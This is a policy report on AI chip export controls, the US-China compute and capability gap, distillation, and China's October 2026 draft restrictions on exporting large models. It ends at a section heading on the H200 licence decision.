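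The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. Location checks could reveal that chips sold to a company in Singapore had ended up in China. They would not detect Chinese firms renting chips abroad, because a chip in Johor is in the same place whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

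### The first weeks

Oracle had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to China's Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns. Even if the chips were only H100s, the lease would have been about 130 times over the new limit. After BIS also tightened its checks on chip factories, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk.

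Governments in the region have reason to cooperate, because BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Those figures could help locate large clusters, but not identify who is renting them.

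John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and breaking understandings between the two governments, and promised "necessary measures" in response.

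Enforcement is the main uncertainty. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue it. The Commerce Department must decide which licences to grant, how to interpret the recommender exception and whom to punish. BIS is taking comments until mid-January 2027, a month before existing data centres need their licences.

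## How far chip controls have held China back

Chinese AI companies have far less computing power than their American rivals, but their best models are only about half a year behind. Many analysts think Chinese labs make up much of the difference by distilling American models. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from export controls, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend on chips.

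### How much computing power Chinese companies have

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk relies on this estimate in an article on what would happen if the United States slowed AI development. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage at 10 to 100 times, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

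The gap between the two countries as a whole is smaller than the gap between their leading labs. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five to one. Country totals include many chips that do not belong to the leading labs. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* (2026) applies the 16-fold figure to the two countries, but that figure fits the labs better.

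The gap in production is much larger. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. This presumably counts chips by who designed them, since TSMC makes Nvidia's in Taiwan. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, and China can't make enough high-bandwidth memory. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is using Chinese memory in only about 16% of the AI chips it is making this year. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Electricity is a smaller problem. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argues that it can't turn the extra power into computing without more advanced chips and memory.

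China therefore still runs much of its AI on American hardware, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that fall just under the export limits. They get others from smugglers or rent them in foreign data centres.

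Using a model of China's chip supply, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips provided about a fifth of the country's AI computing power as of November 2026. Rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they made up about a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. That third was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls the figures illustrative, and its earlier estimate, from April, had put the rented share of total computing power at more than a third.

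There are also signs that Chinese labs have trained leading models on chips that they could not legally import. Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI, found what ChinaTalk describes as the fingerprint of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in six models from four Chinese labs. This evidence is indirect, because DePue inferred the hardware from the finished models. Chris McGuire said in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that the White House has accused Moonshot, another Chinese lab, of training its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand. If these claims are right, the best Chinese models do not show what Chinese labs can do without banned chips.

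### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch uses it to measure China's lag, the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. From 2023 to the end of 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025, a little below the 147 that OpenAI's o3 had reached in April. But Alibaba had already released a model in July that scored 145. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the average is more reliable than any single comparison.

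The lag in the size of training runs looks much longer. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a year later ChinaTalk put the largest released Chinese model at about 2 × 10^25. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, may have used 5 × 10^26, about 25 times as much as the largest released Chinese model.

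However, training compute predicts a model's score poorly. Kimi K2 Thinking used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated compute but scored only about two points lower. GPT-5 used about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4 and scored higher.

Other estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (2026) reports his explanation that Chinese labs may be unintentionally tailoring their models to the public tests. An American government study from May found a gap similar to the one he found on private benchmarks.

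Britain's AI Security Institute, on the other hand, found that leading Chinese open-weight models had moved closer to the best closed models. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports. The institute tested only cyber tasks. A joint US-UK assessment of cyber capabilities placed Kimi K3 about six months behind American models, although its developer, Moonshot, claimed that it was comparable to the best of them.

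The smallest published gap is from Stanford University. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. This is a difference in scores, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

By late 2026 the gap between the top American and Chinese models' scores had widened on at least one index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the widening came from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method, which lowered the Chinese models' relative position.

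All these comparisons use public release dates. ChinaTalk's article on a slowdown adds about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

### Why a 16-fold advantage should be worth about 13 months

IFP used the past relationship between compute and capability to calculate that Chinese labs should be about 13 months behind, nearly twice the lag that Epoch AI observed.

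The growth rates from earlier sections give a similar result. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. The two together are worth a 12-fold increase in compute each year. A lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is then behind by

ln 16 / ln 12 ≈ 1.12 years, or about 13 months

The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve.

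| Yearly efficiency gain | Combined yearly growth | Lag with a 16-fold disadvantage | Lag with a 4-fold disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 24 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 13 months | 7 months |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 10 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 9 months | 5 months |

Cutting a 16-fold compute disadvantage to fourfold halves the lag at any growth rate. For this reason, 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to that of having four times as many chips.

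The calculation assumes that both sides know the same algorithms and devote the same share of their chips to training, but neither is certain. A company with few chips and many users may have to spend a larger share of its computing power on running models, which would leave it further behind. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, compute accounts for a lag of only ten months, which leaves three or four months of catching up to explain instead of six.

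### How much distillation contributes

IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (2026).

Distillation saves compute because a Chinese developer can train on solutions that an American model has already found by trial and error. American firms find these solutions through reinforcement learning and related techniques, which now take up more than half of their computing power, up from 5% in early 2024. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that the American company's chips generate the data, which leaves Chinese chips free for other work. Other Chinese labs can then learn from the first lab's model.

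The experimental evidence is thin. IFP relied on results such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In one, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But DeepSeek owned the more powerful model and could see all of its reasoning, so the experiment does not show how much a very large model gains from the outputs of an American competitor's model whose reasoning is hidden.

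The volume of copying is easier to document. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and attributed 151 million messages in three months to Alibaba alone. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from research into industry. Neither source measures how much better the resulting models became.

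The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that distillation has as large an effect as its volume suggests. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he argues that most distillation is fairly harmless work, with one model cleaning up or refining existing data, and that the operations Anthropic described in an earlier report had a very mixed impact. He agrees that good data in a particular area can help a lab catch up much faster.

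ByteDance's experience is some evidence for a larger effect. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. This is only one company, but he had little reason to exaggerate how far his own policy had set it back.

ChinaTalk's article on a slowdown argues that Chinese labs gain more than 6.5 months by following American ones, because they can also wait for the price of training data to fall, use methods that American labs have already shown to work, or steal secrets. The article estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months without any of these advantages, although adding further gains to IFP's figure would imply a somewhat longer lag.

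New defences against distillation may soon provide a better test. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the lag should grow noticeably over the next few releases. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months. But the United States restricted chip rentals at about the same time, so either measure could explain a longer lag.

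### Whether scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient

The lag may also be short because Chinese developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese labs concentrate on efficiency partly because they lack computing power and capital. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits these labs with leading the world in research on efficient models and cites as an example DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs as it generates text.

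If this explanation is right, the controls were partly counterproductive because they forced Chinese labs to improve. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that labs with little compute probably could not keep up through efficiency and borrowed ideas. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who argues that there is little reason to expect such labs to find better algorithms faster than labs with more compute. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, and American labs can run more experiments.

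Chinese labs also publish many of their methods, so American labs can adopt them and run them on more hardware. A published method therefore closes the gap only until American labs copy it. Efficiency gains from published methods may explain individual successes such as R1, but they are a weak explanation for a lag that has stayed short for years. Unpublished methods are harder to rule out, as is the possibility that Chinese labs have become better at using each chip.

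### What the rental rule could add

ChinaTalk modelled how much the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of computing power. It counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because training an advanced model takes a large cluster.

The delay at the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month for every ten percentage points of the computing power Chinese companies would have rented that the rule blocks. The rule would therefore have to block a little over half of it to cause a delay of about six months. This share is the largest unknown in the model and accounts for about half of the spread in its results.

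That depends on how many licences BIS approves, how broadly it reads the exception for recommender systems, and how many chips reach Chinese users through intermediaries. The last problem could be serious. Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under criminal investigation, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia's chips. But when Malaysia began to require permits for AI chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours, though some buyers may have found other routes or rented chips instead.

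A six-month delay in computing power would put Chinese models less than six months further behind. If the rule stopped 55% of rentals today, Chinese labs would lose about 18% of the computing power they can use for advanced training, and the American advantage would rise from 16 to one to nearly 20 to one. With the 12-fold yearly growth assumed above, this would add only about one month to the lag in capability. The effect would be larger by 2028 if Chinese companies would otherwise have rented many more chips. It would also be larger if the lost clusters were the only ones large enough for certain training runs.

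Early signs are consistent with chip controls having some effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, though the postponements could have other causes. It also cites a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in Asia.

### What would have happened without the controls

The total effect of the controls is the main unknown, because no one can observe how China would have done with free access to American chips since 2022. Epoch AI's lag figures start in 2023, after the first controls, so they include no earlier period for comparison. The controls also did not have their full effect from the start, because H800 sales to China remained legal until October 2023.

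The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made one of the few attempts at a comparison. It tentatively estimated that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls, and noted that they were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025.

If ending the controls had only removed the extra cost, the same money would have bought 1.6 times as much computing power, equal to about two months of growth at a 12-fold yearly rate. But Chinese companies might also have spent far more if they could have bought the chips they wanted. The 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba sought for Southeast Asia would have added roughly as much computing power as China's entire rented supply. With four times as much computing power, Chinese labs would have been more than six months closer to the frontier on the same assumptions,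 and might have nearly caught up if they had also kept distilling.

Part of the shortage would have existed without the controls, because China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, by 80,000 Hours' count. Beijing is responsible for another part. After the United States approved sales of the H200 chip in January 2026, the Chinese government told companies to hold off buying it to protect domestic chipmakers.

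Anthropic nevertheless calls the controls "incredibly successful" and argues that the American lead could grow to 12 to 24 months if the government closed the remaining loopholes and stopped distillation. The lower end matches IFP's estimate of the lag without distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from both measures, which is a reason to treat its praise with some caution.

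#### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

The controls may also have made China's chip industry stronger than it would otherwise have been. Chan describes an aggressive effort to bring nearly every part of the supply chain into China under American restrictions. The results are visible in Huawei's designs. Epoch AI reports that Huawei built its own network to connect the 384 chips in its CloudMatrix system because the older standard it had used was more than ten times slower than Nvidia's. The new network has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's and weaker software support, but the gap is closing.

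DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's. A developer that has made this switch has less reason to return to American chips if the rules change. This supports Jensen Huang's argument that export limits create customers for Nvidia's Chinese rivals.

But Huawei can't sell those customers more chips than it can make, and the equipment and memory controls limit its output. Without any controls, Chinese factories would have faced more competition from Nvidia but could have bought ASML's best machines and as much foreign memory as they could afford. The 50-fold gap in production suggests that supply has been a tighter limit than demand so far.

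## Export controls on the models themselves

Governments can also restrict exports of the models that companies train on advanced chips. The United States wrote such a rule in January 2025 but dropped it before anyone had to comply. In October 2026 China published a broader draft, which uses the same compute threshold and adds tests of size and ranking. A model is a file that its owner can copy, publish or let people use remotely, so both governments had to decide which of these counts as an export.

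### Ways a model can cross a border

The clearest case of exporting a model is sending its weights (its parameters) to a customer abroad. The customer can then run the model without the developer's help, train it further or remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Licensing the model to a foreign company has the same effect if the licence includes the weights.

A developer can also run its model on servers in another country. The weights then cross the border even though customers never receive them, and whoever owns the servers may be able to copy them. If the developer keeps the model at home and lets foreigners use it through a website or an API (a connection that carries requests from a customer's software), only the requests and answers cross the border. Customers can't run the model themselves, but they can collect its answers for distillation.

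Foreign employees are a harder case. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Letting the same employee chat with the finished model reveals much less than giving them its code. China's commerce ministry, by contrast, asks whether restricted technology leaves China, so letting a foreign engineer read the code in Beijing may not count as an export until she takes it out of the country.

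### The American rule of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule set national ceilings on chip imports and also added entry 4E091 to the US control list, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes this as the first US export control on model weights. Exporting the weights to any country required a licence, with some exceptions. BIS also extended its foreign direct product rule to the weights, so a company could not avoid the control by training on American chips in another country.

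The control would also have affected cloud providers. If a foreign company had rented chips in Virginia, trained a model above the threshold and downloaded the weights, the download would have been an export. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warns that the provider could be liable for aiding a violation, and advises providers to ask whether such a customer intends to export the model. The control would have narrowed the gap that the November 2026 rental rule leaves for data centres in the United States, but only for very large training runs.

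The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the entry to "closed-weight" models. American export rules generally do not apply to information that its owner has published, and a licence can do little to contain a file that anyone may download. As a result, a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one hospital in India, but not to post them online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download them. The exemption made little difference in January 2025, because the largest Llama model had used less than half the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it would have mattered more once someone published a model above that threshold.

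BIS dropped the entry on model weights with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with other countries. Both objections apply more to the rule's chip quotas than to its control on weights. The entry would probably soon have covered at least one closed model, Grok 4, which xAI released in July.

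National Law Review lists no control on model weights among the main parts of the replacement rule. The Commerce Department has instead issued orders against particular models, though it had withdrawn one on Anthropic's core models by July 2026, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin.

### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of many more. Twenty-three of the proposed additions concern AI, and the rest cover solar power and biomedicine. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI additions.

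A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints saved during training, source code, the architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. So a company could need a licence to share its training code even if it did not share the weights.

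The ranking test is the vaguest. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that it relies on public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, and that a model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The draft does not name the rankings, which often differ. A cheap, popular model could make the top ten for usage without being especially capable. A model can also drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones, so a developer might avoid the test by waiting a few months.

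The other AI entries cover much more than large models. This table draws on *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin.

| Field | Export ban | Export licence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on "core data" and offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service |
| AI agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Technology for planning, tool use, teamwork between agents and strategic decisions, above set thresholds |
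| Cybersecurity | AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack sensitive systems | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks |
| Detecting fake media | Systems at least 95% accurate that protect China's cross-border network data | Systems at least 98% accurate |
| Chips and clusters | None | Certain processor and memory designs; methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
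| Speech and language | None | Voice identification and translation of Chinese and minority languages, above set thresholds |

#### Data and agents

The data tests apply separately from the tests of compute, size and ranking. Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Core data is a more sensitive class. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a company that trains a model on important data may need a licence even if it sends only the weights abroad.

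Two exclusions apply to important data. The first covers data that anyone may lawfully obtain from public sources. The second applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the data used, does not substantially improve core research capability in its field, and does not reappear in the model's answers. The developer must also have taken the necessary security measures. If regulators measure the share in tokens, 0.1% of the 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be 33 billion, or roughly 330,000 books at 100,000 tokens each. Neither exclusion exempts a model from the other tests.

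The agent entries set technical criteria, including how many steps an agent can complete, how often it succeeds and how well it operates other systems. A product does not need a licence merely because it can use tools or carry out a series of tasks. An agent that meets the criteria moves from the licence list to the ban list if its developer intends it mainly for sensitive state systems.

#### Services, open releases and automatic licences

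The ministry's draft would exempt access through an API, an app or a website from the controls on large models, along with "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device. The draft does not define "lightweight" (National Law Review, 2026). It would also exempt technology already made public through an open release or an academic paper.

A first open release does not qualify for that exemption, because the technology is not yet public when the developer uploads it. The ministry instead proposes an automatic licence, which would let a company export almost as soon as it filed the paperwork. For an ordinary licence, the exporter needs a letter of intent from the authorities before it begins serious negotiations with a customer.

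| What the developer does | US entry 4E091, never enforced | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sends closed weights to a foreign company | Licence, unless an exception applies | Licence |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Licence, unless an exception applies | Automatic licence possible |
| Runs it on a foreign company's servers | Licence, unless an exception applies | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | No licence | Automatic licence proposed |
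| Lets foreigners use it through an API | No licence, because no weights leave | No licence |

Automatic licences could also cover chip production abroad, work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources. Banned technologies would not qualify. For restricted technologies, the authorities have not yet published the procedure or said who will be eligible, so it is unclear how automatic the licences will be.

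#### What is already in force

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including exports already under way on that date. Registration is a filing, not a request for permission. A company must register if it transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Foreign ownership was also the issue in Meta's blocked purchase of the agent company Manus.

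Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which according to ChinaTalk may refer to open releases and sharing code within a corporate group. In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license.

Registration does not seem to have stopped open releases. In *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 relays a claim by a state broadcaster's social media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing within a week. The broadcaster had an interest in reassuring the industry, but the claim would be easy to disprove if those releases had not appeared.

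The licence requirements and bans are not yet in force. Public comments closed on 15 November. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that Beijing would probably adopt the proposals by the end of the year. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal.

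### Why the size test matters most for now

No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26 FLOP by October 2026, but ChinaTalk counted four with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Judging by its name, the last of these appears to have 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. Such a model would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than five times as many as DeepSeek used.

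Any of the four models whose weights are already public would be exempt, so the size test will mostly affect future models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would need to grow by only a quarter to reach the threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The ranking test might cover more models than the size test, including V4-Pro, but companies can't apply it until regulators choose the rankings. The size test is also unsettled. The law firm Han Kun has asked how regulators will count the parameters of a model that uses only some of them for each token. If they count only active parameters, none of these sparse models would come close to 2 trillion, and the test would have almost no effect. The catalogue will need to specify total parameters to cover the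 models Beijing appears to be targeting.

#### Effects on design and timing

A developer planning a model with 2.1 trillion parameters would lose little by staying below the limit, but Alibaba would have to shrink its planned models by about 60 to 80%. It could make up some of the lost capability by using more active parameters or more training text, but both take scarce computing power. Few developers would shrink their models that much if an automatic licence really required only a filing.

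Companies could also keep the large model in China and offer a smaller one for download elsewhere. According to Reuters, a person briefed on discussions at Chinese labs said the worst case would be separate domestic and foreign versions of a model. A distilled version below 2 trillion parameters might not need a licence if it did not make the top ten in some ranking.

ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to release large models before the final list takes effect. A company that publishes its weights in time does not need the new licence for them. Rushing to publish may leave less time to test the model for dangerous capabilities, which would work against the safety aims that officials cite in defending the rule.

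It may become easier for foreign customers to use a Chinese model as a service than to obtain its weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the concern among Indian businesses that run such models themselves to control their data and costs. They could keep the versions they have but might not get the next ones. Developers could still train models of any size in China and sell access to them worldwide, so the Straits Times's expectation that the restrictions will hamper Chinese development of larger models seems overstated.

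#### Training on rented chips

The draft could cause more trouble for Chinese labs that use foreign data centres. To train or run a model in Malaysia, a lab normally has to send its code there, and often the weights of an earlier version too. Researchers at major labs want to know whether they may still use foreign-owned servers this way.

The draft is most lenient towards data centres that Chinese companies build and operate abroad, but American rules make it hardest to buy advanced chips for those sites. A lab that used a foreign-owned data centre instead might need a Chinese export licence for its code, and the operator might need an American licence under the November 2026 rule. A large training run in Johor could therefore need approval from both governments.

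### What Beijing may want

The ministry gives safety as its main reason for the AI controls. It says criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure. The bans on malicious-code tools and on agents for sensitive systems fit this explanation well, as does the licence for AI that finds software vulnerabilities.

Fear of misuse does not explain the draft's rules for large models well. If it were the main concern, officials would worry most about open releases, which anyone can download and alter, yet the draft gives these an automatic licence. A model can also need a licence because it ranks in the world's top ten for safety, which is not a sensible measure of danger. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, but an old model that can help someone write malware remains just as dangerous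 when newer ones exist.

All of this is easier to explain if Beijing wants to protect valuable know-how. High rankings and efficient training methods are worth money whether or not they are dangerous, and they lose value as competitors catch up. China has used the catalogue this way before. CSET reads the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-linked newspaper Global Times, Chinese analysts say that updating the catalogue helps prevent "the outflow of core technologies". Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that China's leaders want to keep research and intellectual property at home and sell access abroad.

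Open releases also count against this explanation, because they give away the weights. But developers usually keep the training data, data-preparation code and training methods secret. Officials may have decided that worldwide adoption justifies giving away the weights as long as competitors can't see how the models were made. Xi Jinping has also described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security, so officials may see less conflict between the two aims than outsiders do.

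Another possibility is that Beijing wants something to bargain with. In 2020 it added algorithms to the catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, presents the new draft as a response to American chip controls. Yang Jingru, of Jincheng Tongda & Neal, also sees the draft as a counterpart to American controls, with Washington restricting the flow of computing power and capital into China and Beijing managing the flow of models out. The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. But it has promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which suggests that Beijing could offer access to Chinese models as a diplomatic favour.

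The controls look weak as a threat against the United States, because American companies have better models and the draft lets almost every Chinese model reach foreigners as a service or an open release. A threat to withhold Chinese models would be stronger against countries that rely on downloading them. Once the controls are in place, Beijing could also delay or refuse licences that it now promises to grant automatically, and it would not need a new rule to do so.

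Protecting know-how best explains the three model tests, and safety best explains most of the cyber and agent bans. The evidence for a bargaining motive is mostly precedent and timing. It would be much stronger if the ministry refused licences during a dispute with Washington and approved them again after the two sides settled.

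## How security reviews weigh rivalry against risk

Technical limits determine whether an American exporter needs a licence, but officials decide whether to grant it. They can weigh the danger of a sale against its effect on trade, an alliance or the American lead over China, and they rarely have to publish their reasoning. The main decisions of 2026, on Nvidia's H200 chip, two Anthropic models and the cloud company Megaspeed, depended heavily on officials' judgement.

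### From application to decision

An exporter files its application electronically with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The BIS rules for processing applications, *Part 750*, give the government 90 days to decide or send the case to the president.

BIS first checks that the exporter has classified the product correctly and supplied the right documents. It considers the product, its intended use, the reliability of everyone involved in the deal and any intelligence about them. It can then decide alone or refer the application to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application except the types they have told BIS they don't need to see. Defense focuses on national security and regional stability, and Energy on nuclear proliferation. State covers all of these, along with missiles, terrorism and sanctions.

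If the departments disagree, the case can go up through three committees to the president.

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 |
| Outside review | State, Defense and Energy each recommend approval or denial | 30 |
| Operating Committee | The chair decides after considering the recommendations | 14 |
| Appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 |
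| Appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the commerce secretary | Majority vote | 11 |
| Appeal to the president | The head of a department that disagrees | 5 |
| Total | | 90 |

Few objections are likely to go that far, because each appeal needs a more senior official's signature. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the first appeal, and the department head must sign the next. The process can also take much longer than 90 days, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions and while officials check on the buyer or consult other governments.

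A department that recommends denying an export has to give reasons and cite the law, while one that recommends approval doesn't have to justify itself in the same way. If a department misses the 30-day deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. The procedure alone therefore makes it easier to approve an export than to refuse it.

When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant the legal basis, its specific reasons as far as national security and foreign policy allow, and any changes that might lead it to reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. The public gets no such explanation, and the review rules do not specify how much commercial benefit would justify a given security risk.

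### Where a review starts

The review standard partly determines how officials handle doubt about a buyer. If they agree that a buyer might pass chips on to the Chinese military but can neither prove it nor rule it out, they would normally reject the application under a presumption of denial and grant the licence under a presumption of approval. Case-by-case review has no default, so officials have to decide how much the sale is worth, which gives trade and diplomacy the most influence in these cases.

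The review standard also affects how many companies apply for licenses. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved sales of the H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it predicted about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal.

According to Legal 500, BIS reviews licence applications for the United Arab Emirates under a presumption of approval. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July, lets some buyers receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. These are UAE government agencies, the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep this exemption if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027.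 Other buyers still need a licence, but BIS has announced that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving the Emirati company MGX.

A company can apply to BIS to join the exempt list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which can formally oppose an ordinary licence, have no stated role in this decision. BIS says it will consider national security, foreign policy and the company's compliance record, but The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined".

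The stated reasons for the change are both security-related and economic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. It also cites the UAE's reaffirmed promise to match its own spending with investment in American AI infrastructure. That promise may be a good economic reason to sell chips to the UAE, but it does not make the chips harder to divert.

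### The H200 decision

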